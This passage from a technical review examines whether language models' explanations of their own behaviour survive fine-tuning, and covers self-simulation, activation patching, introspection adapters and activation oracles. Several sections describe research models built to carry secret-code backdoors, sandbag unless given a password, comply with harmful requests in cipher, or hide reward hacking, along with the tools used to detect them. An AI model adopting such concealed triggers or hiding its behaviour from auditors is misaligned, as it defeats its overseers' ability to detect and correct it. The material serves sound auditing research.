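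This does not contradict Guo and colleagues' result. Karvonen and colleagues evidently scored predictions against experiments on the original model, which measures earlier-model match. Guo and colleagues' claim is about how that score differs from current-model match, and the two could differ in only a few cases when the model has barely changed.

Karvonen and colleagues recommend doing explanation training after all other training, using the penalty to preserve the finished model's behaviour. The labels could then describe the model that people will use. The problem would return with the next update, but a developer willing to repeat the experiments and the training for each release may not need explanations that stay accurate as the model changes.

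*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a similar attempt on the larger Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers added an "observer", a separate role in which the same model answers questions about what the assistant did or will do. The observer's training labels described the original assistant, so the researchers worried that if training changed the assistant, the observer would learn to describe one that no longer existed. To prevent this, they alternated the observer's training with on-policy distillation, in which the model writes responses as the assistant and is trained to bring their probabilities closer to the original model's.

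The assistant changed anyway. The researchers had the new assistant answer 120 training prompts five times each and checked whether the labels still fit. Only 70% of the labels about predicted behaviour held, and only 34% of those about a hidden trait, such as a persona set by a concealed instruction. The 34% figure probably overstates the change, because the researchers wrote each of those labels about a single response, and a fresh response from the original assistant might not have fitted it either. They did not test the original assistant this way. But the new assistant's answers were much shorter, so some of the change is real.

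The observer nevertheless detected behaviour such as sycophancy, lying and cheating on coding tests almost equally well in both assistants. Its average AUC was 0.907 on the original assistant's transcripts and 0.899 on the new one's, so stale labels had evidently not made it useless. These scores don't show coupling, however, because the observer reads the transcript before it answers, and the transcript may contain much of the evidence. The observer was also trained through a rank-32 adapter, well below the rank at which Guo and colleagues first saw coupling in a smaller Qwen model.

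A fairer test would ask the observer to predict the assistant's replies to prompts on which the old and new assistants behave differently. Under pressure from a dangerous context, the new assistant gave at least one false answer on 29 questions. The original had not lied on 14 of these, which makes them candidates for the test. The observer's predictions on those 14 would show whether it describes the old assistant or the new one, though a reliable estimate would need many more questions.

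## Why explanations can follow the weights

Binder et al. and Guo et al. both found that after a model is changed, its explanations can fit the new version better than the old one. The leading account is that a model explains itself by running the computation that produces the behaviour and reporting a property of the result. If fine-tuning changes that computation, the explanation changes too, even without new explanation labels to train on.

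### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues proposed this self-simulation and describe it as two steps inside the network. One of their prompts asks for the next country after "Laos, Peru, Fiji", and the self-prediction question asks for the second character of the model's response.

1. The earlier layers process the list much as they would if it were the whole prompt, and arrive at "Togo".
2. The later layers extract the second character of "Togo", and the model outputs "o" without ever writing the country's name.

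If fine-tuning then makes "Mali" the more likely continuation, the same two steps give "a".

Old labels could teach the model this procedure as long as most of them are still true of it. Simulating and reading off the answer is then correct for most training questions, and the same procedure works for every kind of question, while memorising requires a separate fact for each kind. It is plausible that training favours simulation for this reason, but this has not been demonstrated.

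For hint questions, the model also has to work out what it would answer without the hint, even though the hint is in the prompt, and compare that with the answer it would give with the hint.

Binder and colleagues have some indirect evidence that simulation occurs. If a model continues a list of animals with "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, then when asked for the second character of its answer, it should give "a" with 70% probability. The training labels contained only the most likely answer for each prompt, so they didn't directly show these probabilities. Yet explanation training cut the average error in Llama 3.1 70B's probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 points, while a different model trained on Llama's behaviour had an error of 21.3. Llama improved less on other properties, but where the improvement occurs, it suggests that the model has access to its whole range of likely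 answers.

### What patching shows

Guo and colleagues looked inside the hint models for signs that answering and explaining share a computation. They used activation patching, as follows.

1. They pair two exam questions that carry the same hint but lead to different behaviour. With "Hint: A", for example, the model might switch from B to A on one question and stay with C on the other.
2. They run the model on both and copy the activation at one layer and one token, in the region of the hint, from the first run into the second.
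3. They measure how far this moves the model's answer towards the answer in the first run.
4. They make the same copy while the model is explaining itself, and measure how far its explanation moves between "would change" and "would not change".
5. They repeat this for many layers and tokens, and correlate the two sets of effects.

The measure of each effect is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{second}}}{\ell_{\text{first}} - \ell_{\text{second}}}$$

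where ℓ is a logit, the raw score a model gives to a possible output before converting scores to probabilities. If the logit is 6 in the first run, 2 in the second and 4 after patching, the effect is 0.5. An effect of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully reproduced the first run's output.

The effects on answers and on explanations correlated at 0.89 in the coupled model and at 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty, whose explanations fitted its earlier behaviour better. The correlation was 0.20 in the original Qwen3-8B, which had no explanation training.

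Each patch is an intervention, so these results are causal evidence that activations at certain places affect both outputs. The lower figures show that this overlap isn't automatic, even though both outputs must get their information about the hint from the same activations. The explanation request begins with the same prompt, and a language model processes text from left to right, so the activations over the prompt are the same whether the model goes on to answer or to explain.

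However, a correlation of 0.89 doesn't show that the two outputs use the same information. One activation contains thousands of numbers, and the answer could depend on some of them while the explanation depends on others. The correlation also doesn't measure how strongly the explanation depends on the shared activations, since it would still be 0.89 if every effect on the explanation were a tenth as large. The comparison between models is also imperfect, because the unpenalised model's behaviour had changed much more, so the models differ in more than coupling.

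A second patching test gave a weaker result. Guo and colleagues compared effects on the explanation with effects on the answer the model gives when the hint is absent. Copying from "would change" prompts into "would not change" prompts moved the two together, but copying in the other direction did not. The effects were also about half as large as in the first test. This test was noisier because, without the hint, the two prompts share fewer tokens to patch. However, a self-simulating model would have to compute the unhinted answer, so the evidence is weakest for the step most important to the account. The researchers do not explain the asymmetry and call their account of the mechanism incomplete.

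### Behaviour stored too late to report

Whether a model's reports share a computation with a new behaviour may depend on where in the network that behaviour is stored. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained an adapter on Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of fictional characters with random preferences, but not to report those preferences. At an early checkpoint, the model's choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. The reports caught up much later, when the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

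The researchers then removed the adapter's layers in sequence. The later checkpoint responded to the removal five or six layers earlier than the first, which suggests that training had moved the preferences to earlier layers. They suspect that the model's existing machinery for putting information into words can use preferences only if they are stored early enough. An experiment on the 40-layer Qwen3-14B supports this. When they trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers, it reported its preferences much better than when they also trained later layers.

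Atkinson and colleagues also compared 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair were trained on the same character, but only one reported accurately. For every part of the adapter, they estimated how much it contributed to choosing and how much to reporting. The similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others, on a scale where 1 means identical. In the accurate models, both tasks relied most on layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, reporting still relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49.

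The accurate models were all built on the later checkpoint and the inaccurate ones on the earlier, so other effects of longer training could contribute to the difference. None of the models had explanation training either. Still, the result suggests that explanations can become outdated even when a model can access its own internals, because an update could change behaviour mainly in late layers without changing the earlier activations that the explanation depends on.

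### The case for general regularities

The rival account is that explanation training teaches regularities that any capable model could learn, such as models' tendency to follow hints on obscure questions. If so, a model's explanations would track a change in its behaviour only when the new behaviour happened to fit those regularities better than the old.

The usual way to separate the accounts is to test for privileged access, using an outside model trained on the same examples.

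| Behaviour to predict or explain | Target itself | Outside model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, properties of short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) | Binder and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, properties of short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) | Binder and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B, effect of removing a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% (Llama-3.1-8B) | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B, effect of patching an activation | 64.0% | 54.1% (Llama-3.1-8B) | Li and colleagues |
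| Llama 3.1 70B, giving way to "Are you sure?" | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) | Binder and colleagues |

The first two rows are the best evidence for privileged access, because each model predicts itself better than the other model predicts it. A difference in general ability could not give both models this advantage. More data would not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

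In the last row, by contrast, Llama had no advantage in predicting its own sycophancy, although both models did much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Zeng and colleagues also found that models had no consistent advantage in estimating how often an edit to a prompt would change their own answers. Qwen3-8B could beat Llama-3.1-8B at explaining Llama's behaviour, and only the pairing of Qwen3-8B with GPT-OSS-20B showed the expected pattern. They conclude that the explainer's general ability matters at least as much as whether it is explaining its own behaviour.

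The type of question may account for much of this disagreement. The country a model names next is specific to that model, which can predict it well by running its own computation. The hint task also depends on the model's particular answers, because a hint that matches the model's own choice doesn't change its answer. Whether a model yields to pressure, or how often an edit changes its answer, probably depends more on things an outsider can learn, such as the difficulty of the question.

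The strongest evidence for the rival account comes from Blandfort and Pawar, who studied models without explanation training. They showed models the exact items from nine behavioural tests and asked them to predict their own rates of behaviours such as sycophancy and reward hacking. These predictions correlated with the measured rates at 0.24. The correlation was 0.28 when the same models were asked about "capable AI agents in general", and 0.35 when the predictions were replaced with the average of other models' self-predictions. The predictions seem to reflect a general theory of how AI assistants behave, which an update to one model's behaviour would not necessarily change.

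The models behaved alike on some of these tests, so there was little to know about any particular model. On two of the tests where behaviour varied most between models, correlations were higher for questions about the model itself (0.11 and 0.22) than for questions about agents in general (−0.09 and 0.02), but all of these correlations are weak.

Untrained models do better at predicting particular outputs. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) asked models to predict their own outputs, such as one of the first ten words of their response to an open-ended prompt. Across four kinds of task, models on average predicted their own outputs better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

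### Similarity instead of self-access

A model may have an advantage in predicting any model similar to it, with itself as the extreme case. Li and colleagues trained several models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B, and a judge model scored the descriptions out of 100. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2, while its predecessor Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 and the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.1. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, or 74.1 when the researchers first trained a map between the two models' activations.

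*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models (2026)* discusses a study by Song and colleagues, who found no advantage in self-prediction beyond what a model's similarity to itself would produce. On the paper's interpretation, models have privileged access to the abstractions they have learned, but these experiments don't show any explicit awareness of their own processing.

Privileged access is a poor test of transfer when the earlier and current models are similar, as they are after a modest update. A model that explains one well should also explain the other fairly well.

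One control that Guo and colleagues ran is more informative, because the outside model started from the same weights as the model it explained. They trained a fresh copy of Qwen on correct explanations of the current model, and it still explained that model less well than the current model did. General regularities don't easily explain this, since the copy also had better labels.

### Accurate reports without self-monitoring

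Singh and colleagues argue that even a clear case of privileged access would not establish introspection in a strong sense. They require that the report depend on internal states that an observer could not recover from the input, and that the model represent those states as its own. Self-simulation meets only the first condition. The model computes "Togo" and extracts a letter from it, as it might from a word in the prompt, without having to represent that it is computing anything.

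They compare this with sentiment analysis, in which a model also reads its internal states, though nobody calls that introspection. They also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeds a certain size. The rule could be highly accurate without monitoring anything as an internal state. By the same reasoning, they attribute a model's advantage in explaining its own activations to architecture, because the model already works in its own representational space, while an outsider has to learn to translate.

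An accurate report can still mislead. Earlier work had found that some models could detect when a researcher had added a concept to their activations. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported tampering in this condition too. When they could also answer that the prompt was the cause, they could not reliably distinguish the two conditions. The models may have been detecting only that something was unusual.

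A related objection is that explanation training teaches the model to ignore the words "Suppose you were asked" and answer the embedded question. The model would treat "What would be the second character of your response?" as "What is the second character of the answer?" It would then predict itself better than an outsider could simply because it tends to give the same answer to two versions of a question.

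An experiment by Naphade and colleagues fits this objection well. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its responses to 500 questions with arbitrary words from a list of 50. The model then became more accurate at predicting its first or second word when asked, though they had never trained it to make these predictions. It may simply have learned to associate each question with a word, and produced that word whether it was asked for a response or a prediction.

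These objections matter for claims about self-awareness, but much less for transfer. A model that predicts its behavior by answering the embedded question uses its current weights, so if fine-tuning changes the answer from "Togo" to "Mali", the prediction changes too, even without any self-monitoring. Such an explanation is useful to a developer who wants to know whether a chatbot still follows hints, even if the model has no concept of itself.

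A more serious threat is that models may store knowledge about themselves. Singh and colleagues point out that the models Plunkett and colleagues trained to report their preferences may have been retrieving a fact about themselves. Such a fact could survive an update that made it false. Atkinson and colleagues found an overlap between choosing and reporting, which is evidence against a wholly separate store, at least in their accurate models.

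### What simulation cannot reach

A model has to simulate itself within the computation it performs before outputting its next token. *The Self-Execution Benchmark (2025)* contrasts language models with a universal Turing machine, which can take its own description as input and run it step by step. A language model cannot run itself this way, so it has to estimate what it would do. In many cases, the larger or more capable models tested were no better at estimating this.

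A model may be able to predict one word of its own output, but a film review takes hundreds of steps, each of which depends on the words already written. This would explain why the models that Binder and colleagues trained could not predict the sentiment or even the length of their longer responses. A model could write the review and then describe it, but a developer could get the same information by running the model.

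Some outcomes of long reasoning are easier to predict than the reasoning itself. Naphade and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to predict, without reasoning, which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. Asking the model for a considered choice may make it weigh the dilemma more carefully, so it need not be simulating the reasoning.

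General tendencies are hard to simulate for a different reason. A model would have to simulate many conversations and count the results to say how often it gives in to pressure. This fits Blandfort and Pawar's finding that training a model to predict individual responses hardly improved its estimates of how often it behaves in a given way.

Motives are harder to determine by simulation. Simulation can predict that a model will recommend a certain product, and perhaps that it would recommend another if the user had a smaller budget. It cannot determine whether the model chose the product because it seemed the best or because training had rewarded mentions of the brand, unless the two motives would lead to different answers under some change to the prompt. Learning to predict short answers also doesn't seem to give models wider self-knowledge. When Binder and colleagues tested their trained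 models on a broader set of questions about themselves and their circumstances, they found improvement only on a task that resembled the training.

The clearest case is explaining how training caused a habit. One model may have learned to prefer cats from number sequences and another from essays praising cats. If both now give the same answers, simulation will produce the same explanations for both. Telling the two models apart requires information about their training, either stored in the weights or recovered by comparing the weights before and after training.

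## Adapters that make fine-tuned models describe their changes

Researchers train an introspection adapter directly to transfer across fine-tuned variants of one model. They train a single adapter on many variants, each with a known habit, to make each variant describe its own habit. They then test whether the adapter also works on variants not used in training.

### Diff Interpretation Tuning

Goel and colleagues introduced the method in October 2025 as Diff Interpretation Tuning. The "diff" is the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. Training minimises

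$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{M\oplus\Delta_i\oplus A}(y_i \mid q_i)$$

where *M* is the original model, $\Delta_i$ is the weight change that gave variant *i* its habit, and *A* is the adapter in training. The symbol ⊕ means adding a change to the weights, $q_i$ is a question such as "What topic have you been trained on?", and $y_i$ is the correct answer.

Suppose three variants tend to mention basketball, Harry Potter and jazz, respectively. All three get the same question and the same adapter, so the right answer depends only on the weight change. An adapter that ignored the weight change would produce the same probabilities for every variant. It could do no better than giving each topic a probability of one third, for a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10. If the adapter gives each variant's own topic a probability of 90%, the loss falls to about 0.11.

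Only the adapter changes during this training, so the labels stay true throughout.

In the main experiment, Goel and colleagues used rank-1 adapters to make 4,760 model variants, each with a hidden habit that has its own topic and code. For example, one variant makes basketball comparisons if the prompt starts with "Your SEP code is 432", followed by any three digits, and otherwise answers normally. They trained on 4,660 variants and tested on the other 100. A judge model scored how close each answer was to the true topic, from 1 to 5.

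| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the variant about its topic | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| Guess from its answers to 20 ordinary questions | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| Guess from 20 answers, with the secret code in each prompt | 4.73 | 4.62 |
| Ask with the trained adapter attached, without the code | 4.76 | 4.82 |

The adapter revealed the topics about as well as knowing the secret code did. It did equally well when the trigger was an invisible character. It needed many variants to train on, and its score rose from 2.32 with 36 variants to 4.17 with 291. Each Qwen3-4B variant took about half a minute to make on one GPU, so the computing cost for all 4,660 was roughly $75.

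In a second experiment, each variant was trained on 100 news stories based on a single headline, which it never saw. With a new adapter attached, the variants reproduced their headlines with an average score of 4.22 for Qwen and 4.56 for Gemma. Summarising a story written by the variant scored 3.65 for Qwen and 4.11 for Gemma.

But neither adapter worked well on the other's variants. On Qwen3-4B, the topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news variants and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic variants, little or no better than asking with no adapter. Each had learned to extract only one kind of change, which Goel and colleagues attribute to the lack of variety in the training data.

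They also trained an adapter to name the secret code instead of the topic. It never named the right code in 100 attempts on any of five models. They suggest that naming a topic only requires triggering some version of the habit, while naming the code requires running the model's code detector backwards, which may be much harder.

All these variants were fine-tuned with small adapters. When Goel and colleagues updated every weight instead, the topic adapter still scored 4.58 on Gemma3-4B but only 2.75 on Qwen3-4B. The Qwen variants had learned their topics, since asking them 20 questions with the code revealed the topics with a score of 4.53. Most of the adapter's answers for these variants got either the top score (31%) or the lowest (43%). Raising the adapter's rank above 16 did not help.

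### Introspection adapters

Shenoy and colleagues kept the same loss in April 2026 but used a larger model, usually Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and a much wider range of habits.

| Category | Variants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times of day |
| Backdoors | 100 | Introduces errors, but only when asked to fix spelling |
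| Heuristics | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful roles | 100 | Downplays fire risks |
| Benign roles | 100 | Acts as a safety-focused medical expert |
| Sandbagging | 28 | Answers maths questions correctly only if given a password |
| Obscured harmful habits | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence, often alongside harmless quirks |

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. To stop the adapter from relying on superficial clues, the researchers removed explicit mentions of the rule from the heuristic variants' training answers. They also mixed ordinary chat into several categories, which weakens the constant shift that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations.

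An adapter trained only to name habits may invent them, so the researchers added a second stage.

1. They train the adapter on 90% of the habits.
2. They attach it to the variants with the remaining 10% and collect the reports.
3. A judge model scores each report from 1 to 10 for how well it matches the true habit.
4. They pair reports that score at least 7 with reports that score at least two points lower. They also pair true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated habits.
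5. They train the adapter with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better report in each pair more probable relative to the worse one.

The second stage increased the share of correct reports, especially on variants unlike those in training. But when the researchers attached an adapter to the original model, many of its reports still described habits from the training set that the model did not have. Every variant in both stages has a planted habit, so the adapter gets little training in reporting that nothing is unusual.

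In a separate experiment, the researchers added yes-or-no questions to the training, such as whether the variant had a particular habit. The model then answered these correctly more than 90% of the time. An auditor could collect candidate habits with open questions, then check them with yes-or-no questions.

Larger models benefited more from the adapter. In the Qwen3 family, the share of answers that correctly described a new habit from the training categories rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without the adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size.

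Adding training categories helped mainly with the kinds of habit the adapter had been trained on. On Qwen3-14B, going from one category to seven raised the rate of correct reports for such habits from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, an outside set of models with concerning habits, the rate rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off. The mix of categories also affects what models report. Including the benign roles cut correct reports of AuditBench's misaligned habits on Llama from 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because training on them biased the adapter toward harmless answers.

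The adapter seems to supply little of the information itself. On Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 adapter at a single layer reached 69% of the performance of a rank-16 adapter across all layers. Without any adapter, words related to one variant's habit were already detectable in its middle layers but faded before the output. If an adapter mainly amplifies information the model already has, it should depend less on the variants it was trained on than an adapter that memorises particular weight changes.

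### Variants made in other ways

Shenoy and colleagues then tested their adapters on models that other teams had trained by different methods for earlier safety research. AuditBench contains 56 models with 14 concerning habits between them, such as secretly promoting a country's interests. The models were also trained not to admit to these habits. An AI agent chats with each model, uses one auditing tool and succeeds if any of its ten guesses about the habit is right.

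The agent succeeded 59% of the time with an introspection adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with activation oracles. Introspection adapters may no longer have the best result, because *LoRAcles* reports state-of-the-art results on AuditBench. It uses language models that take a fine-tuned model's adapter weights as input and answer questions about them.

Scoring only the best of ten guesses doesn't penalize wrong guesses, so a tool can score well while producing many false leads. A developer checking a real model would have to investigate all ten guesses.

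In the other tests, models with the adapter attached often described what they did but not when or why. Shenoy and colleagues built nine models that comply with harmful requests written in a cipher and refuse the same requests in plain text. Another model condensed each model's reports into five guesses, and in 57.8% of runs one of the five identified the missing refusals. None of the reports mentioned the cipher. In one successful run, the correct guess ranked second, behind a guess that the model downplays medical emergencies, a false claim that the researchers say the adapter often produces.

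Another model had learned to exploit 52 biases of a reward model, the system that scores responses during reinforcement learning, and to conceal this. Across 100 general questions, its answers disclosed 16 of the 52 with the adapter attached and 2 without it. The model had picked up one of those 16 habits without direct training. Its answers never stated its central aim of getting high reward scores. This may be because each label used to train the adapter described a habit, and none explained what several habits had in common.

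The last test used two sandbagging models from a UK AI Security Institute exercise in which ten detection methods had failed. With an adapter attached, these models claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models, which do not sandbag. A single claim is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging. If one model in ten were sandbagging, only about 19% of such claims would come from a sandbagger.

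Asking many questions and comparing rates would be more reliable, but 15.8% is an average, and some harmless models might make the claim much more often. Shenoy and colleagues had no ordinary Llama variants as a control. They also warn that the sandbagging models may share some unrelated feature with the sandbagging variants in the training set. The wording of the claims supports this caution. A typical one, "I will answer current events questions incorrectly unless a password is included", copies the form of the training labels and doesn't match what the two models do.

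### Habits the model already had

These tests all concern habits that fine-tuning added to the original model. The adapter has more difficulty getting a model to describe a habit the original model already had, because every variant shares that habit and no training label describes it. Shenoy and colleagues measured how much harder this is, using two habits from AuditBench. One is giving Anthropic researchers uniformly positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. The other is hard-coding the test answers when a programming problem is impossible, then presenting the result as a complete solution.

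They compared two orders of training for each habit.

- **Habit added later.** They train an adapter on variants of an ordinary model. They then attach it to a version of that model with the AuditBench habit.
- **Habit already present.** They start from a model that has the AuditBench habit and make all the variants from it. They train a new adapter on these variants, with labels that describe only the habits they added, and attach it to the starting model.

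| Condition | Share of answers that described the habit, for the two habits |
|---|---|
| No adapter | 0% and 0% |
| Habit added later | 22% and 26% |
| Habit already present | 8% and 10% |

The researchers were surprised that the last figures were above zero, because training works against reporting a habit that a variant shares with the starting model. When a variant that also misspells words is asked about its unusual behaviour, the training label mentions only the spelling, not the flattery or the hard-coded tests. An adapter that had learned only to describe differences from the starting model would never mention the shared habit. The 8–10% suggests that the adapter also learned something more general about describing behaviour. In their ICML 2026 abstract, Shenoy and colleagues say that their method induces "faithful introspection" in the original model, which is a generous description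 of these rates.

The drop of more than half means that an adapter's reports depend on which version of the model its makers used as the starting point, which matters more for a model that changes repeatedly. Suppose a developer trains an adapter in January, and an update in March makes the model flatter its users. For the January adapter, the flattery counts as a change. If the developer trains a new adapter from the March model, the flattery becomes part of the starting point, and the model may report it much less often even though its behaviour is the same. Developers should consider this when deciding when to retrain an adapter.

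Asking more questions can partly make up for the lower rate. If answers were independent, ten questions would produce at least one correct report 92% of the time at a rate of 22%, but only 57% of the time at 8%. At the lower rate, it would take about 30 questions to reach 92%, and the auditor would have to find the true habit among more invented ones.

The size of the drop is uncertain because the experiment covers two habits, with adapters trained on only two categories and without the preference stage. Some of the drop could also come from the setup of the second condition rather than the habit's familiarity, because the researchers attached the adapter to a starting model with no added weight change, a situation that never occurred in its training. Attaching the same adapter to new fine-tunes of the starting model and asking about the old habit would help separate these two possible causes.

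The 0% baseline is also too easy to beat, because it comes from models without an adapter. A better baseline would be how often models with an adapter report these habits without having them. The grading accepts any report of the same general kind of behaviour, so an invented claim about excessive praise might count as a correct report of the first habit.

### Side effects of ordinary fine-tuning

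Developers usually want to know about changes that nobody planned. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, trained adapters to report these changes. The team downloaded 213 fine-tuning adapters from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, 121 for Qwen3-14B and 92 for Gemma3-12B-it. Their makers had trained them for tasks such as answering medical questions, writing in Occitan and talking like a pirate.

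The researchers gave each fine-tuned model and its original 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks. A judge model scored each response from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance. The label depends on the difference between the two average scores in a category:

$$\Delta e_{i,c} = e_c(M_i) - e_c(M_0)$$

Here $M_0$ is the original model, $M_i$ is the fine-tuned model and $e_c$ is the average score in category *c*. If the original averages 1.5 on fraud and the fine-tuned model averages 1.8, the difference is 0.3 and the label is "slightly riskier". A difference of less than 0.08 in either direction counts as "largely unchanged", and a difference of 0.60 or more counts as "substantially" riskier or safer.

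Many categories became riskier on average, but copyright became safer for both models, and the fine-tuned models differed widely. Some of these shifts were deliberate, since the names of some adapters indicate that their makers were training models to refuse harmful requests or to write insecure code. The collection is also less varied than its size suggests, because 17 of the 99 Qwen models used for training appear to be checkpoints from three runs of one coding project.

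#### An adapter that sees the update separately

In a standard introspection adapter, the output of each layer is the sum of three parts:

$$h = W_0x + \Delta h + BAx$$

where *x* is the input to the layer, $W_0x$ is the output of the original weights, $\Delta h$ is the contribution of the fine-tuning, and $BAx$ is the contribution of the introspection adapter. The adapter receives only *x*, so within a layer it can't tell what the fine-tuning contributed. Yoshida and colleagues propose a delta-aware adapter that takes the two other parts as separate inputs:

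$$h = W_0x + B\,\big[A_1\,\mathrm{LN}(W_0x)\,;\,A_2\,\mathrm{LN}(\Delta h)\big]$$

LN is layer normalization, which puts the numbers on a common scale, and the semicolon means joining two lists of numbers into one.

In this design, the fine-tuning's contribution passes through the new adapter before reaching the layer's output, so the model that answers no longer runs the fine-tuned model's own computation. The result is therefore a self-explanation in an even looser sense than with a standard adapter. Adding the fine-tuning contribution back did not improve the results.

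#### Accuracy on new models and new categories

The researchers trained on nine categories and held out four, along with some of the fine-tuned models. The table shows how often each method correctly labelled a model as safer, riskier or unchanged. "Majority" always gives the most common label in the training data. The probe reads the fine-tuned model's activations while that model processes the question.

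| Test | Model | Majority | Probe | Standard adapter | Delta-aware adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | Qwen | 64.6% | 66.4% | 71.6% | 72.6% |
| | Gemma | 53.7% | 50.9% | 52.7% | 60.6% |
| Familiar models, new categories | Qwen | 43.7% | 64.8% | 62.1% | 66.9% |
| | Gemma | 45.0% | 64.7% | 60.9% | 61.2% |
| New models, new categories | Qwen | 48.4% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 56.3% |
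| | Gemma | 51.0% | 47.1% | 43.6% | 51.9% |

The large gains over the majority baseline are all on familiar models, where the adapter could succeed by recalling its training labels. It trained on nine labels for each of these models, and a model that became riskier in most of those categories probably became riskier in a tenth category too. Only the new models test whether an adapter can describe an update it was not trained on. On new models in familiar categories, the delta-aware adapter beat the majority baseline by 7 to 8 points.

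When both the models and the categories were new, its lead was 8 points for Qwen and 1 point for Gemma. The standard adapter did worse than the baseline on both. The 8-point lead is imprecise because 12 held-out Qwen models and four categories make only 48 combinations, so 8 points is about four combinations.

Accuracy overstates the Gemma result. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the three labels, so it penalises always giving the same label. It was 26.3% for the delta-aware adapter, 36.7% for the standard adapter and 22.5% for the majority baseline. The delta-aware adapter evidently gave the most common answer almost every time.

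Noise in the labels may have lowered all these scores. One of the held-out categories, political persuasion, has only 20 requests, so a two-point change in one response's score moves the average by 0.1. That is enough to change the label from "largely unchanged" to "slightly riskier".

Probes are often as good as the adapters. Averaged over both models and all accuracy and F1 measures, the probe scored higher than the delta-aware adapter on familiar models (54.1% against 52.3%) and lower on new ones. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that these results alone do not show a clear practical advantage for adapters.

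#### Written reports

An adapter can also produce an explanation in words, which a probe cannot. The researchers trained both kinds of adapter to write reports of 200 to 300 words on how a model's behaviour had changed. A judge compared these with ten reference reports based on the real responses of the original and fine-tuned models. A written report can describe a mixed change that a single label would hide. For example, one reference report on cyberattacks describes a model that stated legal limits more explicitly when it refused but still helped to draft ransomware negotiation messages.

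Both adapters scored much higher than the fine-tuned models without adapters, and the delta-aware adapter scored higher than the standard one in all six combinations of model and test. But a fine-tuned model with no training in writing these reports is a weak comparison. The researchers did not include a generic report on how fine-tuning usually affects each category, which would be the equivalent of the majority baseline. Some of the improvement could therefore come from learning what these reports usually contain.

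The researchers found some evidence that the adapters use the update. They chose pairs of fine-tuned models that had shifted in opposite directions in the same category, and copied activations from one to the other just before it wrote "safer" or "riskier". Copying only the fine-tuning contribution tended to move the delta-aware adapter's answer in the expected direction. With the standard adapter, the effect was smaller and sometimes went in the wrong direction. They used only pairs for which both models answered correctly across all 50 wordings of the question, so this describes how the adapters work when they succeed.

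### Limits on the kind of update

This type of adapter works only on variants of the base model it was trained with. Yoshida and colleagues had to train separate adapters for Qwen and Gemma, and a developer who moves to a new base model has to train another, which includes making a new set of variants with known habits. Shenoy and colleagues say that this work may limit the method where developers need to iterate quickly, although applying a finished adapter to another variant takes little work.

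Most of the variants in these experiments also come from fine-tuning with small adapters. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) reports that LoRA, which trains such adapters, and full fine-tuning leave weight matrices with very different structures. Success on one kind of update may therefore not carry over to the other. The only direct test here is by Goel and colleagues, whose adapter mostly worked on full updates to Gemma3-4B but often failed on Qwen3-4B.

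The delta-aware adapter also needs the fine-tuning contribution as a separate input, which is readily available while the fine-tuning adapter is still separate. After a merge or a full update, a developer could recover it by subtracting the original weights from the new ones, but Yoshida and colleagues tested only separate adapters.

An introspection adapter can still work on a model that has been through several rounds of training. The reward-seeking model went through three stages and the cipher models through two, and the adapter still got them to describe some of their habits. But those stages were all designed to instil or hide particular behaviours. A full post-training run changes many behaviours at once, and nobody has yet shown that an adapter can get a model to describe those changes.

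## Explainers that read the earlier model's activations

In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues trained activation oracles on the original model's activations alone, so using the oracles on a fine-tuned version cleanly tests whether they transfer.

### How an oracle reads an activation

The oracle starts as a copy of the original model. Its prompt gives the layer that the activations came from, along with the placeholders and the question. Early in the oracle's own processing, the experimenter changes its activation at each placeholder:

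$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

Here $h_i$ is the oracle's own activation at placeholder *i*, and $v_i$ is the activation it should interpret. The formula keeps the direction of $v_i$ but replaces its length with that of $h_i$, so activations from different layers enter the oracle at the same scale.

Karvonen and colleagues then trained an adapter on about a million examples of three kinds:

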